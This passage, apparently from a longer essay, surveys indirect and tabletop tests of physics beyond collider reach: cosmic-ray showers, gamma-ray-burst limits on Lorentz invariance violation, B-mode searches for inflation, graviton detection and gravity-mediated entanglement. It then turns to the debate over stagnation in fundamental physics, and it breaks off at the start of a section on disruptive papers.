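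Natural high-energy events can show how protons typically behave at energies that no collider has reached. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina covers 3,000 square kilometres. *Probing hadronic interactions at the 100 TeV scale* (dos Santos, 2025) reports that the observatory has measured the proton-proton cross-section at 57 TeV. The observatory also records more muons than computer models predict, and the gap widens with energy.

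The detectors record only the shower, not the first collision, so explaining the gap requires assumptions. Abdul Halim, Abreu and colleagues (2026), in *Proton–air interaction properties at √s ≃ 100 TeV*, found that most models also place the densest part of the shower too high in the atmosphere. They assumed the error lies in how the models treat the first collision, and calculated how much more of its energy would have to go into particles such as protons and pions. To explain the muons as well, this increase would have to be 2.8 to 4.6 times larger. They acknowledge the method could fail if the error lies only in later collisions, or if unknown physics changes the shower. Dos Santos thinks small errors accumulating through the shower are more likely than a large one at the start.

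Natural accelerators also have an upper limit. Lacki estimates that the magnetic fields of known astronomical objects can accelerate protons to only about 10^21 electronvolts. A proton with that energy hitting a stationary one would give a collision energy about 100 times the LHC's. The Planck energy is about 9 × 10^12 times higher than that collision energy.

### Light from distant explosions

A tiny effect can become measurable if it accumulates over a long enough distance. In relativity, light in empty space has the same speed whatever its energy. In some proposed theories of quantum gravity, the structure of space slows energetic photons slightly. The simplest version gives a speed of

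v ≈ c(1 − E/E_QG)

where E is the photon's energy and E_QG is the energy at which the effect would become large. For a photon of 31 GeV, with E_QG equal to the Planck energy, the speed changes by 2.5 parts in 10^18. Over seven billion years of travel, that adds up to about 0.6 seconds.

This estimate ignores the expansion of the universe. The photon had more energy earlier in its journey, and the expansion stretches any delay that has already built up. The full formula in *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (Cao, Aharonian and colleagues, 2024) gives a delay of about 1.2 seconds.

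In May 2009 the Fermi space telescope detected a gamma-ray burst at about this distance, including a 31 GeV photon that arrived within a second of the burst's start. A later analysis found that E_QG must be at least 7.6 times the Planck energy if higher-energy photons travel more slowly, and at least 10.7 times if they travel faster.

A much brighter burst, only about two billion light-years away, followed in October 2022. LHAASO, an observatory in Sichuan, recorded more than 64,000 of its photons, with energies between 0.2 and 7 TeV. Cao and colleagues sorted the photons into ten groups by approximate energy and checked whether the burst brightened and faded later in some groups than in others. If E_QG were the Planck energy, the highest-energy group would have arrived about seven seconds after the lowest. The team found no significant lag, which puts E_QG at more than 8 to 9 times the Planck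 energy.

If a burst emitted its energetic photons early, that head start could hide a real delay. But the two bursts were at very different distances, so the same head start would not cancel the delay in both. Piran and Ofengeim independently analysed LHAASO's public data in *Lorentz Invariance Violation Limits from GRB 221009A* (2023) and found a limit of about six times the Planck energy. They regarded the difference in distance as a reason to trust the result.

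Another result from the 2022 burst shows how easily people can read new physics into an odd signal. Early reports included a photon of about 18 TeV, which collisions with background starlight should have destroyed on its way to Earth. *Lorentz invariance violation from GRB221009A* (2023) shows that the photon could have survived if E_QG were at most a tenth of the Planck energy, but notes that unknown low-mass particles could also explain its survival. The arrival times now rule out Lorentz invariance violation as the explanation, at least in its simplest form. *Constraints on Lorentz invariance violation from the LHAASO observation of GRB 221009A* (Yang, Bi and Yin, 2023) uses photons of only up to about 13 TeV, whose survival is less surprising.

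So physicists have tested a claim about the Planck energy without a machine that reaches it. However, the test works only because the assumed effect is proportional to E/E_QG. If it were proportional to (E/E_QG)² and E_QG were the Planck energy, the seven-second lag would shrink to about 2 × 10^-15 seconds. For this case, Cao and colleagues could set only a lower limit on E_QG of 7 × 10^11 GeV, which is less than a ten-millionth of the Planck energy. The result also doesn't count against string theory, which in its usual form predicts no change in the speed of light.

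### The energy of inflation

The most energetic events that left a record may have occurred in the first moments of the universe. If inflation happened, it stretched tiny quantum fluctuations to astronomical size. Fluctuations in density became the hot and cold spots of the cosmic background radiation, and fluctuations in gravity became gravitational waves.

Those waves would have left a mark on the background radiation's polarisation, the direction in which its light vibrates. A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another, so when the radiation last scattered off electrons, each electron would have received slightly brighter light from some directions and scattered polarised light towards us. To a good approximation, density variations alone produce only polarisation patterns that look the same in a mirror. Gravitational waves also produce swirling patterns,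 called B-modes, that look different in a mirror.

Cosmologists describe the strength of the waves by r, the ratio of their power to that of the density variations. As *unimpeded* (2025) notes, the energy of inflation is proportional to the fourth root of r. With the measured strength of the density variations, the relation is

energy of inflation ≈ 10^16 GeV × (r/0.01)^(1/4)

This is roughly the energy that each particle would have in a hot gas as dense as the universe was then.

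| r | Energy of inflation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 0.036 | 1.4 × 10^16 GeV | present upper limit |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10^16 GeV | easy to detect if current plans succeed |
| 0.003 | 7.5 × 10^15 GeV | about the smallest detectable value by 2035 |
| 0.000001 | 1.0 × 10^15 GeV | beyond any planned experiment |

The energies in the table range from about 70 billion to a trillion times the LHC's. Measuring r would therefore give physicists information about energies far beyond the reach of any collider.

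In March 2014 the team behind BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced that it had detected swirls that implied an r of about 0.2. In *Landmark Discovery*, Hall (2014) called the evidence worthy of a Nobel Prize. Within a year, a joint analysis with the Planck satellite team showed that dust in our galaxy, which also emits polarised light, could account for the signal.

The upper limit has since fallen from 0.09 to 0.062 and then to 0.036, according to *Constraints on Attractor Models of Inflation and Reheating* (2025). The 0.036 limit uses South Pole data up to 2018. In August, Steiger, Ade and colleagues confirmed in *Status of BICEP Array and Integration of the 220/270 GHz Receiver* (2026) that it was still the tightest, with a standard error of 0.009. They were preparing an analysis of data up to 2024.

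They aim to reduce the error to about 0.001 by 2034. That requires a new receiver to measure the dust, and they had installed seven of its twelve detector modules. It also requires a correction for the gravity of galaxies, which bends the background light on its way to us and creates additional swirls.

The Simons Observatory in Chile is running a parallel search. UT Austin College of Natural Sciences' *Now Fully Online, Simons Observatory Begins Probe of Universe’s Birth* announced in November 2026 that the whole observatory was working. Abril-Cabezas, Adachi and colleagues (2025), in *The Simons Observatory*, forecast an error of 0.0012 by 2035, or 0.0007 if dust and noise interfere less than expected. Jo Dunkley, the observatory's spokesperson, thought the swirls might appear in about five years, according to 王 (2026), in *西蒙斯天文台捕捉古老“余晖”，观测早期宇宙*. A larger American project, CMB-S4, would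 have gone further, but its funders cancelled it.

The waves may never be detected. The energy of inflation is proportional to the fourth root of their power, so inflation at a tenth of the energy would produce waves with a ten-thousandth of the power, and finding nothing would not rule out inflation at lower energies. Cosmic variance is a small obstacle, because the signal is strongest in patches about two degrees across, and the sky contains many of them.

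If the swirls appear, cosmologists will have to show that inflation caused them. Sudden changes of state in the early universe, or defects such as cosmic strings, could also have made gravitational waves. *First constraints on causal sources of primordial gravitational waves* (2026) sets the first limits on such sources from B-modes. Their effects could not have been correlated over distances that light had not had time to cross, so their waves should be weaker on the largest scales. Measuring the swirls at several sizes could therefore distinguish these sources from inflation.

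Physicists are also planning laboratory tests of quantum gravity, so Gough (2026) goes too far in *Searching for Elusive Signals in the Cosmic Microwave Background* by calling these waves the only way to observe it. Waves from inflation would be good evidence that gravity obeys quantum rules, but would probably not show which theory of quantum gravity is right. At the present limit on r, the expansion rate during inflation corresponds to an energy of about 5 × 10^13 GeV. The expected corrections from quantum gravity are about the square of the ratio of that energy to the Planck energy, or one part in 10^11. For a given model of inflation, any theory that reduces to general relativity at that energy should therefore predict almost exactly the same waves.

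### Quantum gravity and dark energy

Some theorists look for the effects of quantum gravity in the recent history of the universe instead. In group field theory, a relative of loop quantum gravity, space consists of vast numbers of discrete "atoms". Their collective behaviour can speed up the expansion of the universe, as dark energy does.

Tsedrik, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Constraining quantum-gravity predictions for evolving dark energy*, compared this theory with DESI's galaxy measurements and a catalogue of exploding stars. They studied w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 if the density is constant. In the theory, w approaches −1 over time in a way that depends on how the atoms interact.

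For one type of interaction, the data constrain w to be extremely close to −1 throughout. A second type allows a small deviation. A third makes w oscillate, and can match a slight dip that the data show at redshifts of about 0.5 to 1. But most of this deviation disappears when Tsedrik and colleagues restrict the theory to conditions in which their approximations should hold.

The results narrow down a theory of quantum gravity without requiring a new machine. They are still a weak test, because the theory allows dark energy either to change or to stay constant. They also leave the number of atoms unknown. The predicted deviation is inversely proportional to the square of that number, so a universe with enough atoms would look just like one with constant dark energy.

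### Accuracy in place of energy

A particle too heavy for a collider to make can still affect lighter particles through brief quantum fluctuations, as the X boson would in proton decay. In an effective theory, the size of such an effect at energy E is usually about

(E/Λ)²

where Λ is roughly the mass of the heavy particle. An experiment with a relative error of δ can therefore detect particles with masses up to about

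Λ ≈ E/√δ

if they interact about as strongly as the known ones.

CERN's electron collider LEP ran for years at 91 GeV, the energy at which it produced Z bosons. It measured several of their properties to about one part in 1,000. Dividing 91 GeV by the square root of 0.001 gives about 2,900 GeV, so LEP could detect the effects of particles more than 30 times heavier than any it could make at that energy.

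Physicists used this kind of reasoning to predict the mass of the top quark. LEP had far too little energy to make a pair of top quarks, but the top quark slightly alters the properties of the Z boson, which LEP could measure. From the LEP data, physicists predicted that the top quark's mass was between about 155 and 200 GeV. In 1995 physicists at the Tevatron found the top quark, with a mass of about 175 GeV.

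If random error were the only problem, FCC-ee's 6 × 10^12 Z bosons would allow an accuracy of one part in 2.4 million, enough to sense particles of about 140 TeV. Imperfect instruments and calculations will probably keep the machine from reaching that accuracy. At one part in 100,000, it could sense particles of up to 29 TeV, about twice the 14 TeV that a 100 TeV proton collider could usefully put into a collision between the protons' constituents.

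But improving accuracy gets harder even faster than raising energy does. Increasing Λ tenfold takes a hundred times the accuracy, which requires 10,000 times as many events because random error falls only as the square root of the number of events. Reaching the Planck energy this way would take about 3 × 10^68 Z bosons, roughly the number of atoms in the Milky Way.

Effects that the Standard Model almost forbids are easier to find, because even a small signal stands out. One is a slight separation of positive and negative charge in the electron. The Standard Model predicts a separation far too small to detect, but many theories with new heavy particles predict a larger one. In 2023 physicists in Colorado reported an upper limit of 4.1 × 10^-30 centimetres, using trapped molecules in an ordinary laboratory. In some theories, this rules out new particles with masses above 10 TeV.

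### What a deviation leaves undecided

A low-energy effect usually reveals only a combination of a heavy particle's mass and the strength of its interactions. In the 1930s, for example, Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay with a single constant, which physicists now know depends on g²/M², where M is the mass of the W boson and g is the strength of the weak force. The measured constant would imply a mass of 37 GeV if g equalled the electric charge, and 123 GeV if g were 1.

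More measurements of radioactive decay alone could not have determined the mass of the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force. In the 1960s Sheldon Glashow, Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam developed a theory that linked the weak force to electromagnetism, and in the 1970s neutrino experiments measured a parameter that the theory had left undetermined. The theory and the measurements together implied a mass of about 80 GeV. CERN converted an accelerator into a collider to look for the particle, and found it at about that mass in 1983.

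Neutrino masses present the same problem today. In 1998 Super-Kamiokande found that neutrinos change type as they travel, which means that they have mass and that at least one type has a mass of about 0.05 electronvolts or more. Very heavy new particles could explain why the masses are so small. If those particles interact with neutrinos with a strength of about 1, their mass is around 6 × 10^14 GeV. If the interaction is as weak as the one that gives the electron its mass, their mass is about 5,000 GeV, which is within the energy range of the LHC. Neutrinos might instead get their mass in some other way.

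The difficulty is worse for quantum gravity. In 1994 John Donoghue showed that physicists can calculate the first quantum correction to Newton's law of gravity without knowing the final theory, because the correction depends only on general relativity and the known light particles. At a distance of one proton width, it is about one part in 10^40. Even a perfect measurement of it could not distinguish string theory from loop quantum gravity, because both would predict the same value, provided that both reduce to general relativity at low energies.

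## Whether quantum gravity can be tested in a laboratory

Physicists do not yet know whether gravity obeys quantum rules, and finding out may not require high energies. Aspelmeyer and Carney point out in *The elusive signatures of quantum gravity* (2026) that no experiment has yet produced a result that only a quantum theory of gravity can explain. In 1975 physicists put neutrons in a superposition of two heights and found that the Earth's gravity affected the two parts differently. The neutrons behaved as quantum objects, but a classical gravitational field would have produced the same result. A test of quantum gravity has to show quantum behaviour in the gravitational field itself.

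Light comes in photons, each with an energy of ħω, where ω is 2π times the frequency. If gravity is quantum, gravitational waves should come in similar packets, called gravitons. The most direct test would be to detect one.

### Dyson's black hole

The physicist Freeman Dyson suspected that nobody ever would. His argument concerns LIGO, which bounces laser light between mirrors to measure how a passing gravitational wave changes the distance between them. A single graviton would change that distance by about a Planck length, L_P, at most. But the uncertainty principle prevents the mirrors from keeping perfectly still. Over a time T, a free mirror of mass M drifts unpredictably by at least about √(ħT/M). The measurement takes at least as long as light needs to cross the distance D between the mirrors, which is D/c. To keep the drift below a Planck length, the mass must therefore satisfy

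M ≥ ħD/(cL_P²) = c²D/G

A mass M collapses into a black hole if it is squeezed within a radius of 2GM/c². For the smallest mass that the formula allows, this radius is twice the distance between the mirrors. LIGO's mirrors are 4 kilometres apart, so each would need a mass of about 2.7 Suns, and the pair would collapse into a black hole.

This is a limit in principle, but only for detectors that work by measuring distances. In his 2012 lecture *Is a Graviton Detectable?*, Dyson claimed only this and left open whether other kinds of detector could succeed. He went further in the Institute for Advanced Study essay *How Incompatible Worldviews Can Coexist*, proposing that no conceivable apparatus can detect a single graviton, which he thought would make theories of quantum gravity "untestable and scientifically meaningless". The physics blog Backreaction (2013) quotes him more cautiously suggesting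 that gravity might be a statistical quantity like temperature, which describes matter in bulk but not single particles, and that whether it is one remains open if nobody can build a graviton detector.

### A detector the size of Jupiter

An atom can absorb a graviton, much as it absorbs a photon, so a detector could consist of many atoms and a way to register an absorption. But an atom's effective target area for a graviton is only about the square of the Planck length, or 10^-70 square metres, while the atom covers about 10^-20 square metres. According to Quanta Magazine (2024), Dyson calculated that a detector as large as the Earth would absorb about four of the Sun's gravitons in five billion years.

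In *Can Gravitons Be Detected?* (2006), Rothman and Boughn looked for the best case that physics allows for detecting a graviton. They imagined a detector made of a ball of hydrogen with the mass of Jupiter, roughly the most that can hold together before gravity crushes the atoms. It would orbit as close as possible to a neutron star, where colliding electrons give off gravitons. Even there, it would absorb at most about one graviton a century.

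Even that assumes the detector registers every electron a graviton knocks loose. In a ball of this size, only about one in a million of these electrons would reach the surface, where a sensor could register it. A honeycomb with sensors throughout would solve this, but it would collapse under its own weight at about a hundredth of the Earth's mass.

Background events from neutrinos are a worse problem. A white dwarf, another possible source of gravitons, emits at least 10^13 neutrinos for every graviton, and each neutrino is at least 10^20 times more likely to hit something in the detector, so there would be at least 10^33 neutrino events for each graviton event. A shield against the neutrinos would have to be light years thick, and it too would collapse into a black hole. Rothman and Boughn found no law of nature that forbids detecting a graviton, but predicted that "no one will ever detect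 one in our universe".

### A bar that absorbs one quantum

All these atomic detectors rely on an electron to absorb the graviton. Tobar, Manikandan and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting single gravitons with quantum sensing*, proposed using the vibration of a heavy metal bar instead. Pikovski (2026), in *Demystifying graviton detection*, a later article by one of the proposers, gives the target area of a bar of mass M and length L as roughly

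σ ≈ GωML²/c³

By the same reasoning, an electron in an atom has a target area equal to the square of the Planck length. A bar's target area is about 10^40 times larger because the bar is so much heavier and longer.

Like an atom, a vibrating bar can have only certain energies. They are evenly spaced, ħω apart. Physicists would first cool one of the bar's vibrations to its lowest energy and then wait for two neutron stars to merge somewhere. The gravitational wave from a merger rises in frequency, and as it sweeps through the bar's own frequency it feeds in a little energy. About 10^36 gravitons would pass through, but gravity acts so weakly that the bar would probably absorb one, a few or none. The probability of absorbing exactly one is

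P = |β|² e^(−|β|²)

where |β|² is the average number absorbed. The highest possible value is 37%, when the average is 1, and designers can choose the bar's mass to achieve this. For a merger like one that LIGO and its European partner Virgo detected in 2017, a beryllium bar would need a mass of about 15 kilograms. An aluminium bar tuned to a slightly higher frequency would need 250. With a heavier bar, the wave would usually add several quanta at once.

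Physicists would monitor the bar's energy continuously and look for a jump of one energy level. LIGO would also detect the same wave, so the physicists could check that the jump happened when the wave passed and that the jump's energy matched the wave's frequency.

The experiment would be difficult even though the bar weighs only 15 kilograms. A straight beryllium bar that vibrates lengthwise at 100 hertz has to be 65 metres long, and at that mass it would be little more than a centimetre thick. It would have to be within a thousandth of a degree of absolute zero, and its vibrations would have to last for billions of cycles. The ratio of the number of cycles to the temperature would have to be at least a hundred times higher than in existing bars. Cosmic rays can also set the bar vibrating. Tobar and colleagues regard measuring the bar's energy as the greatest challenge, since one quantum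 at 100 hertz is less than a trillionth of an electronvolt. Experimenters have detected single-quantum changes in energy only in objects with masses of micrograms, about a billion times lighter than the bar.

The proposal doesn't require a planet or a neutron star in the laboratory. Testing quantum gravity had seemed to face a limit of resources, or a more serious one, but under this proposal it faces a present limit.

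### What a click would prove

Carney, Domcke and Rodd (2023) argue in *Graviton detection and the quantization of gravity* that a click in a detector sensitive to single gravitons would not show that gravity is quantised. They accept that such detectors can be built, and in one sense physicists have already built one. CAST, a telescope at CERN, uses a strong magnet in which a gravitational wave would partly turn into X-rays, and it could respond to waves so faint that gravitons would arrive one at a time. No known source emits enough gravitons at that frequency.

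In the photoelectric effect, light above a certain frequency knocks electrons out of a metal one by one. Albert Einstein took this as evidence for photons in 1905. Later physicists showed that a classical light wave would also eject electrons one by one, and only above a minimum frequency, because the electrons themselves are quantum and can only jump between fixed energies. A classical gravitational wave could make a quantum bar jump in the same way, and at the same average rate as gravitons would.

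Some experiments do require photons. A classical wave divides at a half-silvered mirror, but a single photon turns up on only one side. Photons can also arrive more regularly than any classical wave allows. With a classical wave, the variance in the number of clicks is never smaller than the mean. If quanta arrive at perfectly regular intervals and the detector absorbs a fraction η of them, the ratio of variance to mean is

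variance/mean = 1 − η

A good photon detector has an η close to 1, so the effect is easy to see. Aspelmeyer and Carney estimate η at about 10^-30 for gravitons in a detector like LIGO. Distinguishing that ratio from 1 would take roughly 10^60 measurements. It would also require a source that emits gravitons with unusual regularity, and nobody can control a neutron star merger to make it do that.

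Pikovski concedes that a click would not prove that gravitons exist, but replies that the classical explanation violates conservation of energy in the individual event, because the bar gains a quantum of energy while the classical wave loses none. In 1924 Niels Bohr, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater proposed a similar theory of light, in which energy was conserved only on average. Experiments ruled it out a year later by detecting scattered X-rays at the same moment as the electrons they had struck. Most physicists would expect gravity to conserve energy in each event too, so a click would be some evidence for gravitons. But nobody could repeat the 1925 check for gravity, because it would require detecting the loss of one graviton from a wave of 10^36.

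### Entangling two masses

*A Spin Entanglement Witness for Quantum Gravity* (Bose and colleagues, 2017) proposes a test that does not involve detecting gravitons. Chiara Marletto and Vlatko Vedral independently proposed the same test that year. Two small masses, each in a superposition of two places, would interact only through gravity. If they became entangled, gravity would have to be quantum.

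Two objects are entangled when neither has a quantum state of its own, so measurements on them show correlations that no separate description of each can produce. According to a theorem of quantum information, two unentangled objects cannot become entangled through local operations on each and classical messages between them alone. A classical field has one definite value at each point, so it should be able to carry only classical messages.

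In the version of Bose and colleagues, each mass is a tiny crystal containing a particle with a spin, which acts like a small magnet. A magnetic field pushes the crystal one way if the spin points up and the other way if it points down. The physicists put the spin in a superposition of up and down, and the crystal ends up in two places. Two such crystals, side by side, have four possible arrangements with different distances between them. In quantum mechanics, each arrangement acquires a phase, which advances at a rate set by its energy. For two masses M a distance d apart, gravity contributes

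φ = GM²t/(ħd)

after a time t. Aziz and Howl (2025), in *Classical theories of gravity produce entanglement*, summarise the original design as masses of about 10^-14 kilograms, with the two places about 0.1 millimetres apart for each mass and a closest distance of 0.2 millimetres between the masses. They would interact for two seconds. A diamond of that mass is about two thousandths of a millimetre across. With these figures, the phases are as follows.

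| First crystal | Second crystal | Distance (mm) | Phase (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| left | right | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| right | left | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| right | right | 0.3 | 0.42 |

The crystals would not be entangled if the first and last phases added up to the same total as the middle two, because each phase would then be a sum of one contribution from each crystal. Here the totals differ by about 0.1 radians. Entanglement would be complete at a difference of π, so the effect is weak and the physicists would have to repeat the experiment many times.

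At the end, the experimenters reverse the magnetic field to bring the two parts of each crystal back together, which leaves the phases in the spins. They then measure both spins and check for correlations that only entanglement can produce. The two main difficulties, according to *Spatial Qubit Entanglement Witness for Quantum Natured Gravity* (2022), are making the parts of each crystal overlap exactly when they meet and preserving the spins' quantum state throughout.

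Gravity also has to be the strongest influence between the crystals. When they are 0.2 millimetres apart, it is about ten times stronger than the remaining electromagnetic force, most of which a conducting screen between the crystals could block. Stray gas is harder to deal with. A molecule that bounces off a crystal carries away information about where the crystal is, which destroys the superposition through a process called decoherence. The pressure would have to be about 10^-15 pascals, or 10^-20 of atmospheric pressure.

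Heavier masses would allow a less extreme vacuum. The phase grows as M², while decoherence from gas grows only as M^(2/3), so a heavier pair could become entangled sooner. Aspelmeyer and Carney calculate that two lead spheres 50 micrometres in size and 100 micrometres apart would become entangled in a hundredth of a second, even if each sphere's two positions were only 100 nanometres apart. Two atoms in the same arrangement would take longer than the age of the universe.

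### How far the experiments have come

By 2026 nobody had come close to the required combination of mass and separation. The heaviest object that physicists have put in a superposition is a sapphire resonator, in which about 16 micrograms of material moved in two opposite directions at once. That is more than a million times the mass in the 2017 design, but the two states were only a few attometres (10^-18 metres) apart, and the design requires a separation over ten trillion times larger.

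Measurements of the gravity of small objects have also improved, but the lightest object whose pull anyone has measured is a gold sphere of about 90 milligrams. The sphere is about nine billion times heavier than one of the crystals, and if it were put into a superposition, it would lose it far too quickly in any realistic laboratory.

Aspelmeyer and Carney consider the remaining obstacles more technical than fundamental and think a direct test may be plausible within two decades. In October 2026 a large international group, Bose, Mazumdar and colleagues, proposed an interferometer for this test in *White paper*. The limit on the entanglement test is therefore a present one, though severe, because physicists cannot yet keep a heavy object in two places at once. The test would not need anything near the Planck energy, because it uses mass in place of energy, and physicists can already work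 with objects far heavier than the Planck mass (about 0.02 milligrams) on a table.

### The dispute over classical gravity

In October 2025 Aziz and Howl argued that entanglement between two masses might not prove that gravity is quantum. The usual theorems treat matter with ordinary quantum mechanics, but physicists' best description of matter is quantum field theory. In that theory, matter can interact by exchanging virtual particles, brief fluctuations that never reach a detector. If gravity is classical, there are no virtual gravitons, but matter still has virtual particles. Aziz and Howl calculated that a classical gravitational field could make two masses exchange these particles and become entangled. They found that this effect would depend on the experiment's dimensions differently from entanglement produced by quantum gravity, so a suitable design could tell them apart.

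Within weeks, Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025) replied in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement* that Aziz and Howl's calculation was wrong. In the approximation that Aziz and Howl use, the energy is a sum of one term for each mass, with or without gravity, so each mass changes separately and the two cannot become entangled. Marletto and colleagues traced the apparent entanglement to a term for the motion of matter that the calculation drops at one step and keeps at another. When this term is treated consistently, the exchange vanishes unless the two masses overlap.

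They also warned about approximations of this kind in general. Rotating two separate quantum objects by a small angle leaves them unentangled, but writing the result as a series in the angle and keeping only some of the terms may produce a state that looks entangled. In *No, classical gravity does not entangle quantized matter fields*, Diósi (2025) avoided this problem by solving the equations without a series, and found no entanglement. In *Classical Gravity Cannot Mediate Entanglement by Local Means*, Marletto and Vedral (2025) argued that no calculation within quantum field theory could overturn a result that follows from general principles of information.

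*Aziz and Howl's Gravity-Induced Entanglement Channel is Essentially Classical Mechanics* (2026) added another rebuttal. The critics appear to be right about the calculation, since an exact solution is better evidence than a truncated series. One of them, Oppenheim, has his own theory in which gravity remains classical, which would be refuted if the masses became entangled.

Part of the objection survives. Marletto and colleagues say that even if Aziz and Howl's mechanism worked, matter would carry the quantum information and gravity would only trigger the entanglement, as a laser can between two atoms. *Gravity-induced entanglement is not a theory-independent witness of nonclassicality* (2025) agrees about the mechanism but points out that an experimenter sees only the entanglement and has to assume that gravity carried it. The paper gives a second example, the Diósi-Penrose model, in which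 a natural process continually measures where matter is and the results determine a classical gravitational field, yet the masses can still become entangled.

So physicists would need to show not only that entanglement occurs, but also that its amount changes with mass, distance and time as GM²t/(ħd) predicts. Marletto and colleagues expect the alternatives to give different amounts, so measurements with different masses and distances should be able to distinguish them.

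### What the result would decide

If the measurements matched the formula, they would rule out ordinary classical theories of gravity and show that a gravitational field can be in a superposition, as in Feynman's example of a particle in two places with a separate gravitational field for each.

The test would reveal little about gravitational waves, because it uses the steady attraction between slow masses. It also would not determine the graviton's spin, which affects how it acts on matter and light. General relativity corresponds to a spin of 2, but a particle of spin 0 could also produce an attraction between slow masses. *Witnessing entanglement between photon and matter due to graviton exchange* (Bose, 2026) proposes entangling a mass with light instead, because only spin 2 gives the observed bending of light. *Revealing the Quantum Signature of Gravity via Gravitational Waves* (Nandi,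 2026) suggests looking for entanglement that a passing wave creates between two tiny oscillators. For a device a micrometre long, the wave's effect would be about a hundred billion times smaller than the oscillator's own quantum fluctuations.

Detecting entanglement would not reveal which theory holds at the Planck scale. The formula for the phase contains only G, ħ and the details of the experiment, so it is the same in every theory that reduces to quantised general relativity at low energies, as is the first quantum correction to Newton's law. The result could therefore be very strong evidence for quantum over classical gravity, but it would not help physicists choose between string theory and loop quantum gravity. Aspelmeyer and Carney add that gravity might instead emerge from unknown "atoms" of space, as the flow of liquid helium emerges from its atoms. Many such models predict extra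 noise in the gravitational force, which other experiments could look for.

Finding no entanglement could teach physicists more, provided they had first shown that their apparatus preserved the superpositions for long enough. String theory and loop quantum gravity both assume that gravity is quantum, so a reliable negative result would count against both. Physicists would then need a classical theory of gravity that works. In the simplest candidate, the gravitational field depends on the average position of matter. Mygdalas (2026), in *Spacetime Quasicrystals and Computational Complexity Theory in the Road Towards Quantum Gravity*, shows that if this theory were true, a single massive particle could in principle be used to solve NP-complete problems quickly. Nobody knows a fast general method for these problems, which include finding the best way to schedule many tasks. Mygdalas takes this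 result as evidence that gravity is quantum, but the argument assumes that nature does not allow such computers, which no one has proved.

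## Whether fundamental physics has stagnated, and why

No experiment has yet shown whether gravity obeys quantum rules. Physicists still describe nature with general relativity, from 1915, and the Standard Model, completed in the mid-1970s. Some call this stagnation. If limits of energy, time and distance caused it, those limits would already be bounding what any scientist, human or artificial, can discover.

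### What the critics claim

The best-known critics are the physicists Sabine Hossenfelder, Lee Smolin and Peter Woit. In *The crisis in physics is not only about physics*, Hossenfelder (2019) says the theories physicists use to describe observations have not changed since the mid-1970s. Experiments have since confirmed the remaining parts of those theories, including the Higgs boson, which theorists predicted in the 1960s. In her view, no experiment has found anything beyond them, despite repeated searches for new particles, dimensions and symmetries. Physicists have known about the theories' main faults for more than 80 years.

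Smolin and Woit made similar arguments in books published in 2006. Smolin wrote in *The Trouble with Physics* that physicists knew no more for certain about the laws of nature than they had in the 1970s. Woit (2020), in *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years*, traces the problem to the Standard Model's success. Until the 1970s, experiments kept producing results that nobody could explain, so theorists knew what to work on. The Standard Model now agrees with experiments up to the highest energies tested, so theorists have lost that guidance. Woit mainly objects that they have responded by holding on to ideas that failed.

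The claim of stagnation covers only a small part of physics. Hossenfelder defines the foundations as the laws that, as far as anyone knows, do not follow from deeper ones. A better theory of superconductors would not count as progress in the foundations, however useful it was.

In *The Present Phase of Stagnation in the Foundations of Physics* (Nautilus), Hossenfelder uses the growth in the number of physicists to estimate how unusual the situation is. That number rose about a hundredfold between 1900 and 2000, or 4.7% a year. At that rate, physicists now collectively work as many hours in 14 months as physicists a century earlier did in 40 years. She doesn't mean this as a serious forecast, because people need time to absorb each other's ideas however many physicists there are. The estimate also assumes that the problems have not become harder.

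Many economists and sociologists make a broader claim, that discoveries in all fields now take more people and money than they used to. Either this claim or the claim that fundamental physics has stagnated could be true without the other. For example, physicists could still be replacing their basic theories but need more people and money to do it. The studies that people most often cite as evidence of stagnation test the broader claim.

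### Physicists' own ranking

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a software entrepreneur, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist, showed scientists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own fields and asked which discovery in each pair was more important. A physicist might compare the Compton effect, which won the prize in 1927, with giant magnetoresistance, which won in 2007. In physics, 93 researchers from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen then calculated, for each decade, how often a discovery made in that decade would be judged more important than one from another decade. Horgan, in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science*, called the resulting article the most substantive recent discussion of the end of science.

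Clancy reports in *Science is getting harder* that physicists preferred the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and rated later decades broadly lower. Chemists and medical researchers rated the second half of the twentieth century above the first. Clancy still takes this as a sign that science is getting harder, because the number of scientists rose so much. The best discoveries should look better when more scientists are working, but they did not improve within the second half of the century.

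The survey supports the critics' claim only weakly. In physics the decline began about forty years before the date they give, so the decades in which physicists built the Standard Model already ranked below the 1920s. The prizes also cover all of physics, not just fundamental physics. They include giant magnetoresistance, an effect in thin layers of metal that made better hard disks possible. And physicists learn the discoveries of the 1920s as students, which may make them seem more important than recent ones.

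Recent work also wins a smaller share of Nobel Prizes than it once did. Before the 1970s, about 90% of the prize-winning papers in physics, chemistry and medicine were less than twenty years old when they won. By 2015, about 50% were. Clancy notes that the Nobel committees may simply be working through a backlog of older discoveries while the discoverers are still alive.

### Research effort

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of an output divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then.

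In an earlier working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and about 10% a year in an average firm. In the American economy as a whole, it fell by a factor of 41 between the 1930s and the 2000s, mostly because research effort rose 23-fold. Growth itself fell by less than half.

These figures depend on treating a constant percentage improvement as a constant amount of progress. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that chips had already become about 32 million times denser since the 1970s, so unsurprisingly, doubling their density again takes more people than the first doubling. Bloom and colleagues accept that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

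None of the study's cases is from fundamental physics. Its method would be hard to apply there because nobody has a yearly growth rate for knowledge of the basic laws. The study makes it more believable that a mature field would need growing effort to keep advancing, but it can't show that any field has stopped.

### Disruptive papers

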